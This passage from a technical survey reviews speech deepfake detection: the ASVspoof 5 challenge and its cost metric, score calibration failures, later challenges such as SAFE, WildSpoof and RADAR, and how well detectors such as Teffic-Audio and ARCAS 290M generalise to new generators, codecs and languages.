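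The recordings in these editions were unusually clean. *ASVspoof 5* (Wang, Delgado and colleagues, 2025) explains that most of the speech came from about 100 people reading sentences in a single sound-absorbing room. Some of the databases also contained shortcuts, meaning differences between genuine and fake recordings that are unrelated to speech synthesis. For the fifth edition, the organisers therefore matched genuine and fake recordings more closely in peak volume, length and the amount of silence at each end.

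### The design of ASVspoof 5

The fifth edition took place in 2024 and drew 53 teams. Its genuine speech comes from LibriVox, a collection of free audiobooks that volunteers read at home or at work with their own equipment. No speaker appears in more than one of the three sets, and no attack does either:

| Set | Speakers | Genuine recordings | Fake recordings | Attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 400 | 18,797 | 163,560 | 8 |
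| Development | 785 | 31,334 | 109,616 | 8 |
| Evaluation | 737 | 138,688 | 542,086 | 16 |

The organisers recruited outside specialists to make the fakes and gave them different amounts of the target person's speech. In one setting, the specialists had about 10 seconds from the same recording session as the sample a speaker-verification system would hold on file. In another, they had about 30 seconds from other sessions, as an impersonator might find online, and in a third, about 20 minutes. The evaluation attacks include zero-shot systems such as YourTTS and XTTS as well as MaryTTS, a much older program. The specialists tuned some attacks against trial detectors, and seven of the 16 evaluation attacks add a filter designed to mislead a detector or a speaker-verification system.

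Part of the evaluation set, both genuine and fake speech, was also compressed with codecs including MP3, several used in telephone and internet calls, and the neural codec EnCodec.

Teams could enter under two sets of rules. In the *closed condition*, they could train a detector only on the challenge's own training set. In the *open condition*, they could add outside data and use speech foundation models, provided that none of this material overlapped with the evaluation set. This ruled out some popular models, such as those trained on the Libri-Light collection, which contains speech from people in the evaluation set.

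### How the organisers weigh errors

Earlier editions ranked stand-alone detectors by EER, which treats a missed fake and a false alarm as equally bad. ASVspoof 5 replaced it with a *detection cost function* (DCF). In the terms used here, the cost at a given threshold is:

DCF = β × (share of genuine recordings flagged) + (share of fakes missed)

The ASVspoof papers, which swap the names of the two errors, write this as β · *P*(miss) + *P*(false alarm).

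The constant β follows from the assumptions that 5% of recordings are fake and that missing a fake is ten times as harmful as flagging a genuine recording. Out of 1,000 recordings, 950 are then genuine and 50 are fake. If flagging one genuine recording counts as 1 unit of harm, flagging all of them would do 950 units, and missing every fake would do 50 × 10 = 500. β is the ratio of the two, 1.90. The formula therefore gives the rate of false alarms nearly twice the weight of the rate of missed fakes, even though each false alarm does less harm, because genuine recordings are so much more common.

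A detector that passes everything has a cost of 1, so a useful detector must have a lower cost. One that makes each type of error 10% of the time has a cost of 1.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.29.

The organisers rank systems by minimum detection cost (minDCF), which they calculate by using the true labels to find the threshold with the lowest cost. They also report the actual detection cost at a threshold fixed in advance.

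### Two ways to build a detector

Most entries in the closed condition were neural networks that started from random parameters and learned only from the challenge's data. The organisers supplied two such networks as baselines. One of them, RawNet2, passes four seconds of audio (64,000 samples) through 20 fixed filters that separate the sound into frequency bands. Six blocks of learned layers then extract features from each short frame, a recurrent network combines the frames into one summary, and the last layers calculate the score from that summary.

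AASIST starts with a similar encoder but treats frequency bands and moments in time as connected points in a network. It learns how much weight to give each connection, so a trace of spoofing in a single band or at a single moment can affect the final score. Other teams used a ResNet, a design from image recognition, and gave it a mel spectrogram instead of the raw waveform.

The other approach, which dominated the open condition, starts with a speech foundation model such as wav2vec 2.0 or WavLM. These models train on very large amounts of unlabelled speech, for example by predicting hidden stretches of a recording from the sound around them. Teams then attach a small classifier and train the two together on labelled genuine and fake speech. The classifier can be simple because the foundation model already provides a detailed description of the sound. Team T36, which came second in the open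 condition, used WavLM followed by a few ordinary network layers.

The organisers' first summary, *ASVspoof 5* (2024), lists the results for every entry. These are the top three in each condition and the two baselines:

| Condition | Entry | EER | Minimum cost | Actual cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed | T32 | 8.61% | 0.244 | 0.996 |
| Closed | T47 | 9.18% | 0.266 | 0.338 |
| Closed | T24 | 10.43% | 0.298 | 0.298 |
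| Closed | AASIST (baseline) | 29.12% | 0.711 | 0.930 |
| Closed | RawNet2 (baseline) | 36.04% | 0.827 | 0.992 |
| Open | T45 | 2.59% | 0.075 | 1.000 |
| Open | T36 | 3.41% | 0.094 | 1.000 |
| Open | T27 | 3.42% | 0.094 | 0.138 |

Every entry in the table except the baselines combines the scores of several detectors. T47 averaged ten.

### Why foundation models win

Several teams entered both conditions, which gives a rough comparison of the two approaches. T45's EER fell from 14.33% in the closed condition to 2.59% in the open one, T27's from 26.17% to 3.42%, and T06's from 28.41% to 5.02%. T47 entered the open condition without a foundation model. Its EER was 9.18% in both conditions, which put it second in the closed ranking and 26th in the open one.

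*ASVspoof 5* (Wang, Delgado and colleagues, 2026), the full report on the results, attributes the advantage to the size of the foundation models and the amount of speech they train on. This matters because the training set contains fewer than 19,000 genuine recordings from 400 readers. A network trained from scratch has to learn from them how much genuine speech varies between people, rooms and microphones, as well as what distinguishes a fake. It can easily treat a peculiarity of the eight training attacks as a general sign of synthesis. A foundation model has already learned much of the normal variation, so it needs the labelled examples mainly to learn what distinguishes a fake.

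The comparison does not completely isolate the effect of the foundation models, because the open condition also allowed other outside data. T45, for instance, added text-to-speech output to its training data. But teams with foundation models filled the top of the ranking even though they used many different classifiers and ways of altering the training data. T31, the best of these teams to use just one detector, had an EER of 5.56%, lower than any closed-condition entry.

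### Results by attack and codec

The hardest attack in the closed condition was MaryTTS, an older type of speech synthesizer that joins short pieces of real recordings. The pieces contain no vocoder or codec traces, so the evidence lies mostly in the joins. Detectors could learn little about joins from the eight training attacks, which were all neural text-to-speech systems. MaryTTS had also been the hardest attack in 2015.

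Two modern systems, including the zero-shot voice cloner XTTS, were the easiest to detect in the closed condition. A detector that catches fakes from recent generators may therefore still miss fakes from old ones.

In the open condition, MaryTTS was among the easiest attacks to detect. This may be because a foundation model trained on long stretches of continuous speech can detect an unnatural join even if no labelled example contains one, though the organisers did not test this explanation. The hardest attack was now YourTTS, another zero-shot system, with a minDCF of 0.33, the same as for a detector that made both kinds of error about 11% of the time. The development set also contained fakes from a version of YourTTS, but the evaluation fakes came from a ready-made copy that anyone could download.

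The amount of speech a generator needs is evidently a poor guide to how easily its output can be detected. YourTTS and XTTS are both zero-shot, but YourTTS was the hardest attack for foundation-model detectors, while XTTS was among the easiest for networks trained from scratch.

Among the codecs, EnCodec degraded detection most, whether on its own or combined with MP3. Codecs that reduce speech to telephone bandwidth had the next largest effect, followed by those that keep a wider range of frequencies. In the closed condition, the best entry had a minDCF of 0.35 on EnCodec recordings and the second-best had 0.55. In the open condition, the better half of the entries had a median minDCF of 0.26 on EnCodec recordings and less than 0.2 on the other codecs.

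EnCodec complicates detection because some speech generators, such as VALL-E, use its decoder to produce fake speech. A genuine recording that passes through the same decoder may acquire the same traces. A detector that relies on those traces will then raise a false alarm, but ignoring them means losing a useful sign of synthesis.

Neural compression also makes it harder to define a fake. ASVspoof 5 counts a recording as fake only if text-to-speech or voice conversion produced it, so genuine speech still counts as genuine after neural compression. Wang and colleagues expect this definition to need revision, because software that cleans up noisy speech can leave similar traces. As phones and calling apps adopt neural codecs, detectors that look for decoder traces will flag more genuine callers.

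### A winning detector that passed every fake

T45 won the open condition with the lowest minimum cost, 0.075. Poor calibration alone raised its actual cost to 1.000, the same as having no detector.

The organisers set the fixed threshold on the assumption that each score is a *log-likelihood ratio*, the natural logarithm of the ratio between the recording's probability if it is genuine and its probability if it is fake. A score of 0 means the recording is equally probable in either case, and a negative score points to a fake. With β at 1.90, the rule that minimises expected loss is to flag a recording only if it is more than 1.90 times as probable if fake as if genuine. The threshold is therefore −ln(1.90), or about −0.64.

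T45's scores ran from 0 to 1, like probabilities. Every score was above −0.64, so the rule passed every recording. It raised no false alarms but missed every fake. Its cost was therefore 1.90 × 0 + 1 = 1.

Wang and colleagues fixed the problem easily by converting each score *y* to ln(*y*/(1 − *y*)), which turns a probability into a log-likelihood ratio if the two classes are equally common. A score of 0.5 becomes 0 and still passes, while a score of 0.2 becomes −1.39 and counts as fake. The conversion keeps the recordings in the same order, so the EER and the minimum cost don't change, but the actual cost fell sharply across a wide range of thresholds.

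T27 had used logistic regression to calibrate its scores before the contest ended. It ranked third by minimum cost, but its cost at the organisers' fixed threshold was 0.138, close to its minimum of 0.094. Of the three leading systems, only T27's would have been useful at that threshold as submitted.

The problem was common. Of the 34 entries in the open condition, 14 had an actual cost of 1.000. The organisers had encouraged calibrated scores but did not require them, and calibration did not improve a team's ranking. Rescaling scores is much easier than building a better detector, but doing it with logistic regression requires labelled recordings that resemble those the detector will process. A bank could easily collect genuine calls, but it would find it much harder to obtain a representative set of the fakes it will receive.

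### ADD and SAFE

Other challenges have tested conditions that ASVspoof left out. The Audio Deep synthesis Detection (ADD) challenges of 2022 and 2023 included noisy fakes, genuine recordings with short fake passages inserted, and a contest in which some teams generated fakes and others tried to detect them. In 2023, teams also had to locate the altered passages and identify the generator. ADD recordings are difficult for detectors trained on ASVspoof data. When Wang and colleagues trained a detector on various combinations of that data, its EER on ADD's noisy fakes was between 24% and 34%.

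*Synthetic Audio Forensics Evaluation (SAFE) Challenge* (Trapeznikov, Cummer and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2025 challenge in which the organisers kept the recordings secret. Teams uploaded their detectors, and the organisers ran them on machines with no internet connection. Each detector had to answer "real" or "generated", so each team chose its own threshold. The genuine speech came from 21 sources, including podcasts, old radio programmes, telephone calls and digitised cassettes in several languages. The fakes came from 13 generators, including ElevenLabs, OpenAI's speech service and Zonos.

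There were three tasks. The first used fakes exactly as the generators produced them, the second put the fakes through compression and other common processing, and the third altered them to evade detection. The genuine recordings stayed the same throughout. The winner, a team from the Politecnico di Milano, had these results:

| Task | Fakes caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Unprocessed fakes | 79% | 5% |
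| Compressed or otherwise processed fakes | 67% | 7% |
| Fakes altered to evade detection | 39% | 8% |

SAFE ranked teams by *balanced accuracy*, the average of the share of fakes caught and the share of genuine recordings passed. Guessing scores 0.5. The winner's balanced accuracy on unprocessed fakes was 0.87 overall, but ranged from 0.98 for the generator Kokoro to 0.68 for Microsoft's Edge voices. The winner raised almost no false alarms on genuine speech from most sources, but its score on a collection of Arabic speech implies that it flagged about 55% of those genuine recordings as fake.

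SAFE's second task and ASVspoof 5 seem to disagree about neural codecs because they treated genuine speech differently. SAFE re-encoded only the fakes, so EnCodec's traces gave detectors an extra clue. The winner recognised fakes that had passed through EnCodec more easily, with a balanced accuracy of 0.92, whereas compression with Opus, which many internet calls use, lowered it to 0.69. ASVspoof 5 also put genuine speech through the codec, which removed the clue and raised the risk of false alarms. Its result is the better guide for any service where real callers and impersonators use the same codec.

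Foundation models did not always do best in SAFE. *Multilingual Dataset Integration Strategies for Robust Audio Deepfake Detection* (2025) describes an entry that came second on the public leaderboard for all three tasks. Its WavLM-based detector did well on the first two, but on the third its balanced accuracy was about 0.5, no better than guessing. A detector built on MAE-AST, another pre-trained audio model, scored between 0.54 and 0.64.

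### WildSpoof and RADAR

Banks need to know both whether a voice is synthetic and whether it belongs to the customer. ASVspoof 5 had a second track for systems that check both. The organisers' speaker-verification system, which had no detector for fakes, had an EER of about 5% when it only had to tell people apart. When the test also included fakes, its cost was 0.69 on a version of the formula that also counts accepting the wrong person. The best entries reduced this to 0.28 in the closed condition and 0.08 in the open one.

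WildSpoof, whose results came out in December 2025, continued this line of work with speech recorded outside controlled conditions. *WildSpoof Challenge Evaluation Plan* (Wu, Jung and colleagues, 2025) describes two tracks, and no team could enter both. Teams in the first built generators that imitated particular people, and teams in the second built speaker-verification systems that had to reject fakes. The organisers then added the first track's output to the second track's test.

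The results again favoured recent data and foundation models. Wang reports in *Unification of speech deepfake detection and speaker privacy protection* that a baseline trained on 2019 data did poorly, newer data improved it, and a foundation model improved it much further. In *BUT Systems for WildSpoof Challenge*, Peng, Li and colleagues (2025) combined several foundation models, including one for general audio as well as speech, with a light classifier.

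*Natural Yet Challenging to Detect* (Sun, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) lists the costs of three verification-track systems on each generator's output. One system had a cost of 0.03 on the easiest generator and 0.52 on the hardest, which was Sun and colleagues' own. They take this as a sign that their speech was the most natural. However, five other generators scored higher on an automatic measure of naturalness, and several were closer to the target voice, so a fake can evidently be hard to detect without being especially convincing to a listener.

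The RADAR Challenge of 2026 tested detectors on more recent generators. *RADAR Challenge 2026* (Luong, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a dataset of more than 100,000 recordings in English, Singapore English, Mandarin, Taiwanese Mandarin, Japanese and Vietnamese. The fakes came from ten generators, including ElevenLabs, CosyVoice 3.0 and Qwen3-TTS. Unlike SAFE, RADAR applied compression, noise, echo and background music to both genuine and fake speech. Teams could train on almost any public data.

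The best EER was 5.10%, followed by 5.67% and 8.04%. The baseline had an EER of 42.6%, not far from guessing, even though it combined the foundation model wav2vec 2.0 with an AASIST classifier. The organisers had used a published version whose labelled training data came from ASVspoof 2019. To stay current, a detector built on a foundation model therefore also needs labelled examples of the kinds of fakes and recording conditions it will meet.

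RADAR's low winning error is encouraging, but only some of the fakes were clones of particular people. Those came from open-source systems, while the commercial services used their own stock voices. The organisers have not yet published separate results for the two groups.

### What a ranking can establish

Challenges are most useful for comparing methods. In ASVspoof 5's closed condition, every team had the same training recordings, so a large difference in score must come from the detector's design, how the team altered the recordings for training, or how it combined several detectors. Hidden labels also prevent teams from choosing the test that makes their system look best.

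The challenges are much less useful for measuring progress from year to year. The best closed-condition EER in 2024 was 8.61%, far higher than the 0.22% of 2019, because the speech was more varied and the attacks were stronger, not because detectors had become worse. RawNet2 and AASIST, which had both performed well on earlier ASVspoof data, had EERs of 36% and 29% on the new recordings.

A winning score also reflects practice on the test. SAFE allowed teams five submissions a day and gave them their scores on part of the data, broken down by anonymous source. The eventual winner's balanced accuracy on the first task rose from 0.52 to 0.87 over the competition, and no team's first attempt reached 0.65. A fraud-detection service gets no such feedback because nobody labels the incoming calls, so its accuracy on new fakes may be closer to that of a team's first attempt than its last.

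Good results on one collection of recordings are weak evidence of good results on another. *Spoofing-Aware Speaker Verification via Wavelet Prompt Tuning and Multi-Model Ensembles* (Farhadipour, Jin and colleagues, 2026) describes a WildSpoof entry trained on the SpoofCeleb database. On unused recordings from the same database, its detector had an EER of 0.16%, and the full system had a cost of 0.05. On ASVspoof 5, the full system's cost was 0.41. Four of the five best open-condition teams from ASVspoof 5 had the same difficulty when they ran their detectors on older ASVspoof data and on internet recordings of public figures. With one exception, every EER rose from less than 5% to more than 10%.

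## Speech detectors tested on unfamiliar generators

Challenge organisers hide some generators from the teams, but they build the training and test sets together, usually from one kind of genuine speech. Running a finished detector on recordings that other people collected is a stricter test.

Müller, Czempin and colleagues ran an early test of this kind in *Does Audio Deepfake Detection Generalize?* (2022). They rebuilt twelve published detectors, trained each on ASVspoof 2019, and tested them on 37.9 hours of real and fake English speech attributed to 58 politicians and celebrities. The fakes came from 219 online clips openly presented as deepfakes, such as Donald Trump reading *Star Wars*. The genuine recordings came from speeches and podcasts by the same people, chosen to resemble the fakes in style and background noise. Researchers still use this collection, called In-the-Wild.

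RawGAT-ST, the most accurate detector on ASVspoof 2019, had an EER of 1.2% there and 37.2% on In-the-Wild. No detector got below 33.9% on In-the-Wild, and many did much worse than guessing. One version of a ResNet had an EER of 80%. An error that far above 50% means that some feature the detector had learned to associate with fakes in ASVspoof was more common in the genuine speech online than in the fakes.

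Training on more data of the same kind barely helped. Müller and colleagues added the ASVspoof 2019 test recordings, which include extra generators, to the training data of RawNet2, the best detector on In-the-Wild. Its equal error rate there fell from 33.9% to 33.1%. They point out that every part of ASVspoof 2019 takes its genuine speech from one studio collection, VCTK.

### The ASVspoof 5 leaders on other data

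Detectors have improved a great deal since 2022, but the problem remains. After ASVspoof 5, Wang and colleagues invited the five leading teams in the open condition to run their systems on older collections, and four agreed. Each test used 3,000 genuine and 3,000 fake recordings. The EERs were:

| Test set | T36 | T27 | T23 | T43 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASVspoof 5 | 3.4% | 3.3% | 4.2% | 4.3% |
| ASVspoof 2015 | 10.8% | 10.4% | 12.3% | 10.6% |
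| ASVspoof 2019 | 16.3% | 17.3% | 16.7% | 26.6% |
| ASVspoof 2021, telephone | 15.7% | 18.7% | 13.1% | 25.6% |
| ASVspoof 2021, deepfake | 11.6% | 10.6% | 14.9% | 14.2% |
| In-the-Wild | 14.7% | 13.4% | 10.2% | 6.9% |

The best entries in 2015 and 2019 had equal error rates of 1.21% and 0.22%. The 2024 systems made many times more errors on the same generations of fakes, even though they use far more capable foundation models. The earlier winners had trained on matching data, and the 2024 systems had not.

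Wang and colleagues also trained one detector, a wav2vec 2.0 model with a small classifier, on seven different combinations of the 2015, 2019 and ASVspoof 5 training sets. They tested each version on 14 collections. The table gives the EER for two of the combinations and the range across all seven:

| Test set | ASVspoof 5 only | ASVspoof 5 and 2015 | Range over seven versions |
|---|---|---|---|
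| LibriSeVoc | 2.0% | 1.6% | 1.1–5.7% |
| DFADD | 1.5% | 2.8% | 1.5–21.0% |
| In-the-Wild | 2.5% | 2.0% | 2.0–12.3% |
| ASVspoof 5 | 10.6% | 12.2% | 9.1–19.6% |
| Sonar | 25.6% | 15.5% | 15.5–37.5% |
| Codecfake | 21.7% | 25.9% | 21.7–36.5% |
| ADD 2022, noisy fakes | 24.1% | 25.2% | 24.1–33.9% |
| All 14 sets, one threshold | 15.2% | 12.7% | 12.7–26.0% |

In-the-Wild has become one of the easier tests. The hard ones are now noisy speech and Codecfake, whose fakes are made by passing speech through neural codecs. Extra training data had mixed effects. Adding the 2015 recordings, with fakes from generators that were nearly a decade old, cut the equal error rate on Sonar by ten points but raised it on Codecfake by four. No version of the detector was acceptable on every collection.

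### Newer cloning systems

None of those collections says much about the cloning systems of 2025 and 2026. Jin and colleagues covered these in RVCBench, where they gave nine existing detectors 300 genuine VCTK recordings and 300 clones from each of 18 generators. In 100 of the clones the voice reads ordinary VCTK sentences, and in the other 200 it reads scripts from scam calls. These are the results for eight of the generators:

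| Generator | Year of paper | Median EER | Middle half of the detectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| StyleTTS2 | 2023 | 11.7% | 6.7–22.0% |
| XTTS-v2 | 2024 | 5.0% | 1.3–8.3% |
| MaskGCT | 2024 | 22.0% | 15.3–34.3% |
| CosyVoice 2 | 2024 | 34.0% | 30.0–41.3% |
| OZSpeech | 2025 | 0.7% | 0.0–1.0% |
| IndexTTS | 2025 | 15.3% | 12.7–26.7% |
| MGM-Omni | 2025 | 34.7% | 31.7–52.0% |
| Qwen3-TTS | 2026 | 41.3% | 28.7–46.0% |

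A generator's age is a poor guide to how hard it is to detect. OZSpeech was the easiest of the 18 to detect, much easier than StyleTTS2, which is two years older. The synthesis method is a better guide. Six generators had a median EER above 30%, including all four that combine a language model with a diffusion or flow-matching stage (CosyVoice 2, Qwen3-TTS, MGM-Omni and GLM-TTS). The other two, Spark-TTS and MOSS-TTSD, predict speech tokens with a language model. But XTTS-v2 also predicts tokens and was easy to detect, so the method only partly explains the results.

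These figures may even overstate the detectors' accuracy. VCTK supplied the genuine speech for all the ASVspoof sets before the fifth, so any detector trained on those sets had already been trained on speech like the genuine half of the test.

A detector can also do well on one new generator and badly on the next. Singh, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *Audio Deepfake Detection in the Age of Advanced Text-to-Speech models*, generated 4,000 clips with each of three recent systems. Dia2 produces dialogue while the text is still arriving, Maya1 uses a language model to predict codec tokens, and MeloTTS is a small model that runs on an ordinary processor. Three published detector designs had these EERs:

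| Detector | Dia2 | Maya1 | MeloTTS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper with MesoNet | 27.2% | 36.0% | 17.1% |
| XLS-R with SLS | 7.1% | 17.6% | 27.1% |
| wav2vec 2.0 with AASIST | 9.2% | 19.6% | 23.3% |

Of the three detectors, the Whisper detector did worst on Dia2 and Maya1 but best on MeloTTS. The other two detectors did worst on the smallest generator. The XLS-R detector, if set to miss only 1% of MeloTTS fakes, would also flag 85% of genuine speech as fake.

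Singh and colleagues attribute the Whisper detector's success on MeloTTS to the smooth spectra that flow matching produces. But they also describe MeloTTS as a VITS model, a different design, so this explanation is doubtful. They work for UncovAI and report that the detector it sells beat all three. For that detector they give only an F1 score, which combines the share of fakes caught with the share of alarms that were correct and can't be compared with an EER.

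### Harder fakes or different fakes

A detector may have a high error on a new generator's fakes because they are closer to genuine speech, or only because they leave traces that were absent from the detector's training data. In *Harder or Different?*, Müller, Evans and colleagues (2024) found a way to measure how much each cause contributes to the error.

Write E(A→B) for the EER of a detector trained on collection A and tested on collection B. If D is the familiar collection and D′ the new one, the rise in error splits into two terms:

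E(D→D′) − E(D→D) = [E(D′→D′) − E(D→D)] + [E(D→D′) − E(D′→D′)]

The first bracket, *hardness*, compares two detectors, each tested on the kind of data it was trained on. It is large only if the new collection is difficult even for a detector trained on it. The second bracket, *difference*, is the part of the error that training on the new collection would remove.

The 2024 study applied this to four detectors, with ASVspoof 2019 as the familiar collection. These are the results for two of them, in percentage points of EER:

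| New test data | RawNet2: hardness | RawNet2: difference | wav2vec 2.0: hardness | wav2vec 2.0: difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same clips cut to 0.25 seconds | 30.4 | 3.0 | 11.8 | 11.2 |
| ASVspoof 2021, telephone | −0.6 | 15.9 | 0.6 | 11.2 |
| ASVspoof 2021, deepfake | −2.2 | 20.3 | 0.1 | 14.0 |
| In-the-Wild | −6.4 | 47.0 | 0.1 | 30.2 |

Cutting clips to a quarter of a second removes evidence, so the hardness term should rise. It does, which is a useful check on the method. On all the new collections, nearly all of the rise in error comes from the difference term. RawNet2's negative hardness on In-the-Wild means that, for a detector trained on that collection's celebrity clips, they are easier to classify than ASVspoof 2019.

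One weakness of the method is that each collection was split into 80% for training and 20% for testing, with the same generators in both parts. If the fakes in a collection also share some accidental property, such as a particular kind of compression, a detector trained on that collection can use it and the collection will look easy. Müller and colleagues trimmed silence from the ends of all clips to remove one known clue of this sort, but others may remain. The result is strong evidence about why detectors failed on these fakes, but because the fakes all date from 2022 or earlier, it is weaker evidence about Qwen3-TTS.

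### What goes wrong in training

A detector can learn to identify fake speech by the silence in a recording rather than by the voice. In the ASVspoof 2019 dataset, the length of the pause before the first word differs between genuine and fake recordings, and a model can get near-perfect results from that alone. The same difference appears in the test set, so a developer can't tell from the score that the model relies on it. An impersonator can remove this clue by trimming the clip.

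Detectors also come to rely on clues specific to the vocoders in their training data. Selvarajan, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Neural Defend ARCAS 290M*, summarise results from ShiftySpeech, a collection that passes the same speech through many vocoders. One detector design had an average EER of 9.1% after training on fakes from the vocoder HiFi-GAN and 32.4% after training on fakes from WaveGlow. The clues a detector relies on may disappear altogether when a whole stage of synthesis changes, as it did when codec decoders replaced vocoders in many systems. Singh and colleagues cite an experiment in which training on codec fakes instead of vocoder fakes cut the average EER by 41%.

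Detectors can also do worse on languages they weren't trained on, even though vocoders and codecs handle every language with the same parameters. Selvarajan and colleagues cite a detector trained on the English part of HQ-MPSD, a collection of recordings in which some or all of the speech is fake. Its EER was 0.3% on English and between 27% and 36% on seven other European languages. The detector had presumably learned what genuine English sounds like, along with whatever it learned about synthesis.

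Playing a clone through a loudspeaker and recording it again can blur the fine detail that distinguishes it from real speech, because the loudspeaker, the room and the microphone all alter the sound. They alter genuine speech in much the same way. Detectors trained on EchoFake, a collection that includes both genuine and fake replayed speech, accepted as genuine only about two-thirds of the replayed genuine recordings in its more varied test set.

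Researchers disagree about whether genuine speech still counts as genuine after it passes through a neural codec. It is labeled genuine in ASVspoof 5, but fake in Codecfake and in part of a similar collection, CodecFake+. Each choice suits some purpose. A bank wants to accept real customers whose calls use a neural codec, while a researcher may want easily made training examples that contain a codec's traces. But a detector that follows one labeling rule will make errors under the other, unless it has some other way to tell the collections apart. This disagreement may explain part of the high error on Codecfake for detectors trained on ASVspoof data.

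### More varied training data

The obvious remedy for unfamiliar fakes is to train detectors on more kinds of fakes. The broadest public source is the Multi-Language Audio Anti-Spoofing Dataset (MLAAD). *A Survey on Speech Deepfake Detection* (2024) describes an early version with fakes from 54 generators in 23 languages. *MLAAD* (2024) now lists 205 generators, with 127 architectures, in 54 languages.

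Across eight test collections, training on MLAAD gave the best results on four and training on ASVspoof 2019 gave the best results on the other four. ASVspoof 2019 has only 19 generators and is entirely in English, yet training on it gave the best results on In-the-Wild and even on MLAAD's own fakes. This suggests that training on more generators and languages doesn't guarantee a better detector. The tests leave mostly open whether training on more languages helps, since there was no comparable many-language collection to test on.

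How developers use training data matters as much as how much they have. Wang and colleagues describe follow-up work in which detectors trained without redundant or unreliable examples matched or beat those trained on all the data. Lopez, Stemmer and Cordourier Maruri (2025), in *Generalizable Detection of Audio Deepfakes*, used familiar foundation models but changed the artificial distortions and the objective used in training. Their detector beat the best single system in ASVspoof 5.

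Foundation models can help, but they don't make up for narrow training data. The public leaderboard Speech DF Arena tests detectors on 14 collections of recordings and ranks them by *pooled EER*, which applies one threshold to all the recordings together. This is harder than averaging 14 separate EERs because no single threshold suits a detector whose scores shift between collections. The published version of AASIST, a small network without a foundation model, has a pooled EER of 32.8%. The figure is 19.6% for a wav2vec 2.0 model with AASIST on top and 43.2% for a model built on HuBERT, another foundation model.

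### Teffic-Audio

*Teffic-Audio* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on which remedies work, because the Amphion Team added them to its detector one at a time. The team built the detector from the foundation model w2v-BERT 2.0 and trained it only on public data. In the team's own tests, the detector's pooled EER on the Speech DF Arena collections is 1.45%, lower than that of any public system on the leaderboard.

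| Training method | Pooled EER | ASVspoof 5 | Codecfake | In-the-Wild |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 deepfake collections merged | 7.16% | 19.65% | 0.10% | 1.45% |
| Equal numbers from each generator | 6.46% | 17.84% | 0.14% | 1.17% |
| More genuine speech added | 5.44% | 13.63% | 0.24% | 1.24% |
| RawBoost distortions added | 5.90% | 17.81% | 0.27% | 1.19% |
| Wider range of distortions instead | 1.45% | 1.41% | 0.75% | 1.32% |

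The last step made by far the largest difference. RawBoost, a common method, imitates noise and faulty equipment. The wider range adds room echo, background music, lost packets on internet calls, and compression with nine codecs, including EnCodec. The generators in the training data stayed the same, so the gain came from training the detector on the ways recordings change before they reach a listener.

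The error on Codecfake rose in the same step, from 0.27% to 0.75%. This is to be expected, because the new distortions pass genuine speech through EnCodec and keep the label "genuine", while training on Codecfake teaches the detector to call such speech fake. The drop on ASVspoof 5 easily outweighs this small increase.

The team also replaced the foundation model with other models while keeping the training method. With this training, the older AASIST design had a pooled EER of 15.7%, about half that of its published version. The smaller version of WavLM reached 9.4% and the larger one 4.3%. Using only the first three of w2v-BERT's 24 main layers gave 4.7%.

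It is less clear how well the detector handles unfamiliar generators, because ten of the 14 test sets come from collections whose training parts it had seen. Many of these collections use different generators for the test, but their training and test parts usually share speakers, studios or audio processing. In-the-Wild and Sonar are the cleanest tests, since the team used no training data from either. The detector's EER was 1.32% on In-the-Wild, compared with 33.9% for the best detector of 2022, and 0.25% on Sonar.

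### ARCAS 290M

Selvarajan and colleagues tested ARCAS 290M, a commercial detector made by their employer, Neural Defend. They ran it on 5.6 million recordings from ten public collections, without adjusting it for any of them, and used its built-in threshold throughout. This makes the results more useful than an EER to anyone who has to set a threshold in advance.

| Collection | Fakes caught | False alarms |
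|---|---|---|
| ASVspoof 5 | 99.9% | 0.2% |
| SpeechFake, 31 generators | 99.9% | 0.4% |
| ShiftySpeech, mostly vocoder fakes | 99.3% | 1.2% |
| EchoFake, original recordings | 99.8% | 0.1% |
| EchoFake, replayed | 57.6% | 0.6% |
| HQ-MPSD, wholly or partly fake | 83.5% | 5.5% |
| LlamaPartialSpoof, wholly or partly fake | 81.5% | 0.0% |
| ML-ITW, social media | 78.8% | 4.3% |

On ASVspoof 5, ARCAS has an equal error rate (EER) of 0.14%, compared with 2.59% for the winner of the open condition. Nearly half of the fakes it missed came from YourTTS, which was also the hardest generator for the teams in the open condition. The company behind ARCAS chose the test collections and scored the results itself, but the data are public, so others can repeat the test. ARCAS also ranks first on Podonos, an independent leaderboard with hidden labels.

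The EchoFake result suggests that recent clones are different from older ones but not inherently harder to detect. EchoFake's fakes come from eleven zero-shot cloning systems, including MaskGCT and CosyVoice 2, on which the nine detectors in Jin and colleagues' test had median EERs of 22% and 34%. ARCAS missed only 13 of about 7,900 original clones. Unless EchoFake's fakes share some accidental property, these generators still leave clear traces, and the older detectors relied on the wrong ones. The result doesn't show that ARCAS would detect clones from a newly released generator, because all eleven systems came out between 2023 and 2025, and a company building a detector in 2026 had time to train on their output.

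ARCAS often misses short insertions, evidently because it responds to traces spread throughout a file and a short insertion leaves too few. It caught between 31% and 37% of recordings in which a speech editor had replaced a single word, but it caught every one when the whole recording had also passed through the editor's neural codec. In LlamaPartialSpoof, where a cloned voice speaks the altered words, it caught 95% of the partial fakes that were at least half synthetic and 4% of those less than a tenth synthetic.

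It also makes more errors on particular codecs and languages. It missed a third of the recordings passed through one version of the codec DAC, although it caught every recording from 28 of the 31 codecs in that test. In HQ-MPSD, it falsely flagged 22% of genuine Polish speech, but less than 5% in each of the other seven languages. It missed only 17 of 741,594 fakes in a collection covering four Indian languages, but that collection contains no genuine speech, so the result doesn't measure false alarms.

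Lowering the threshold would not catch most of the missed fakes. On ML-ITW, the detector gave half of the fakes it missed a score of 0.007 or less, on a scale from 0 to 1 where 1 means certainly fake. If an operator sent only the uncertain cases to a human reviewer, the reviewer would not see these fakes.

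## Face and video detectors tested on unfamiliar generators

Face detectors share the main weakness of speech detectors. They do well on fakes from familiar generators but often fail on fakes from new ones. Face generation tools have changed even more from one generation to the next than voice tools have. Early deepfakes replaced a face in existing footage. Current models can generate the entire picture, so a detector that has learned to look for the edge of an inserted face may not find one.

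### What face detectors look for

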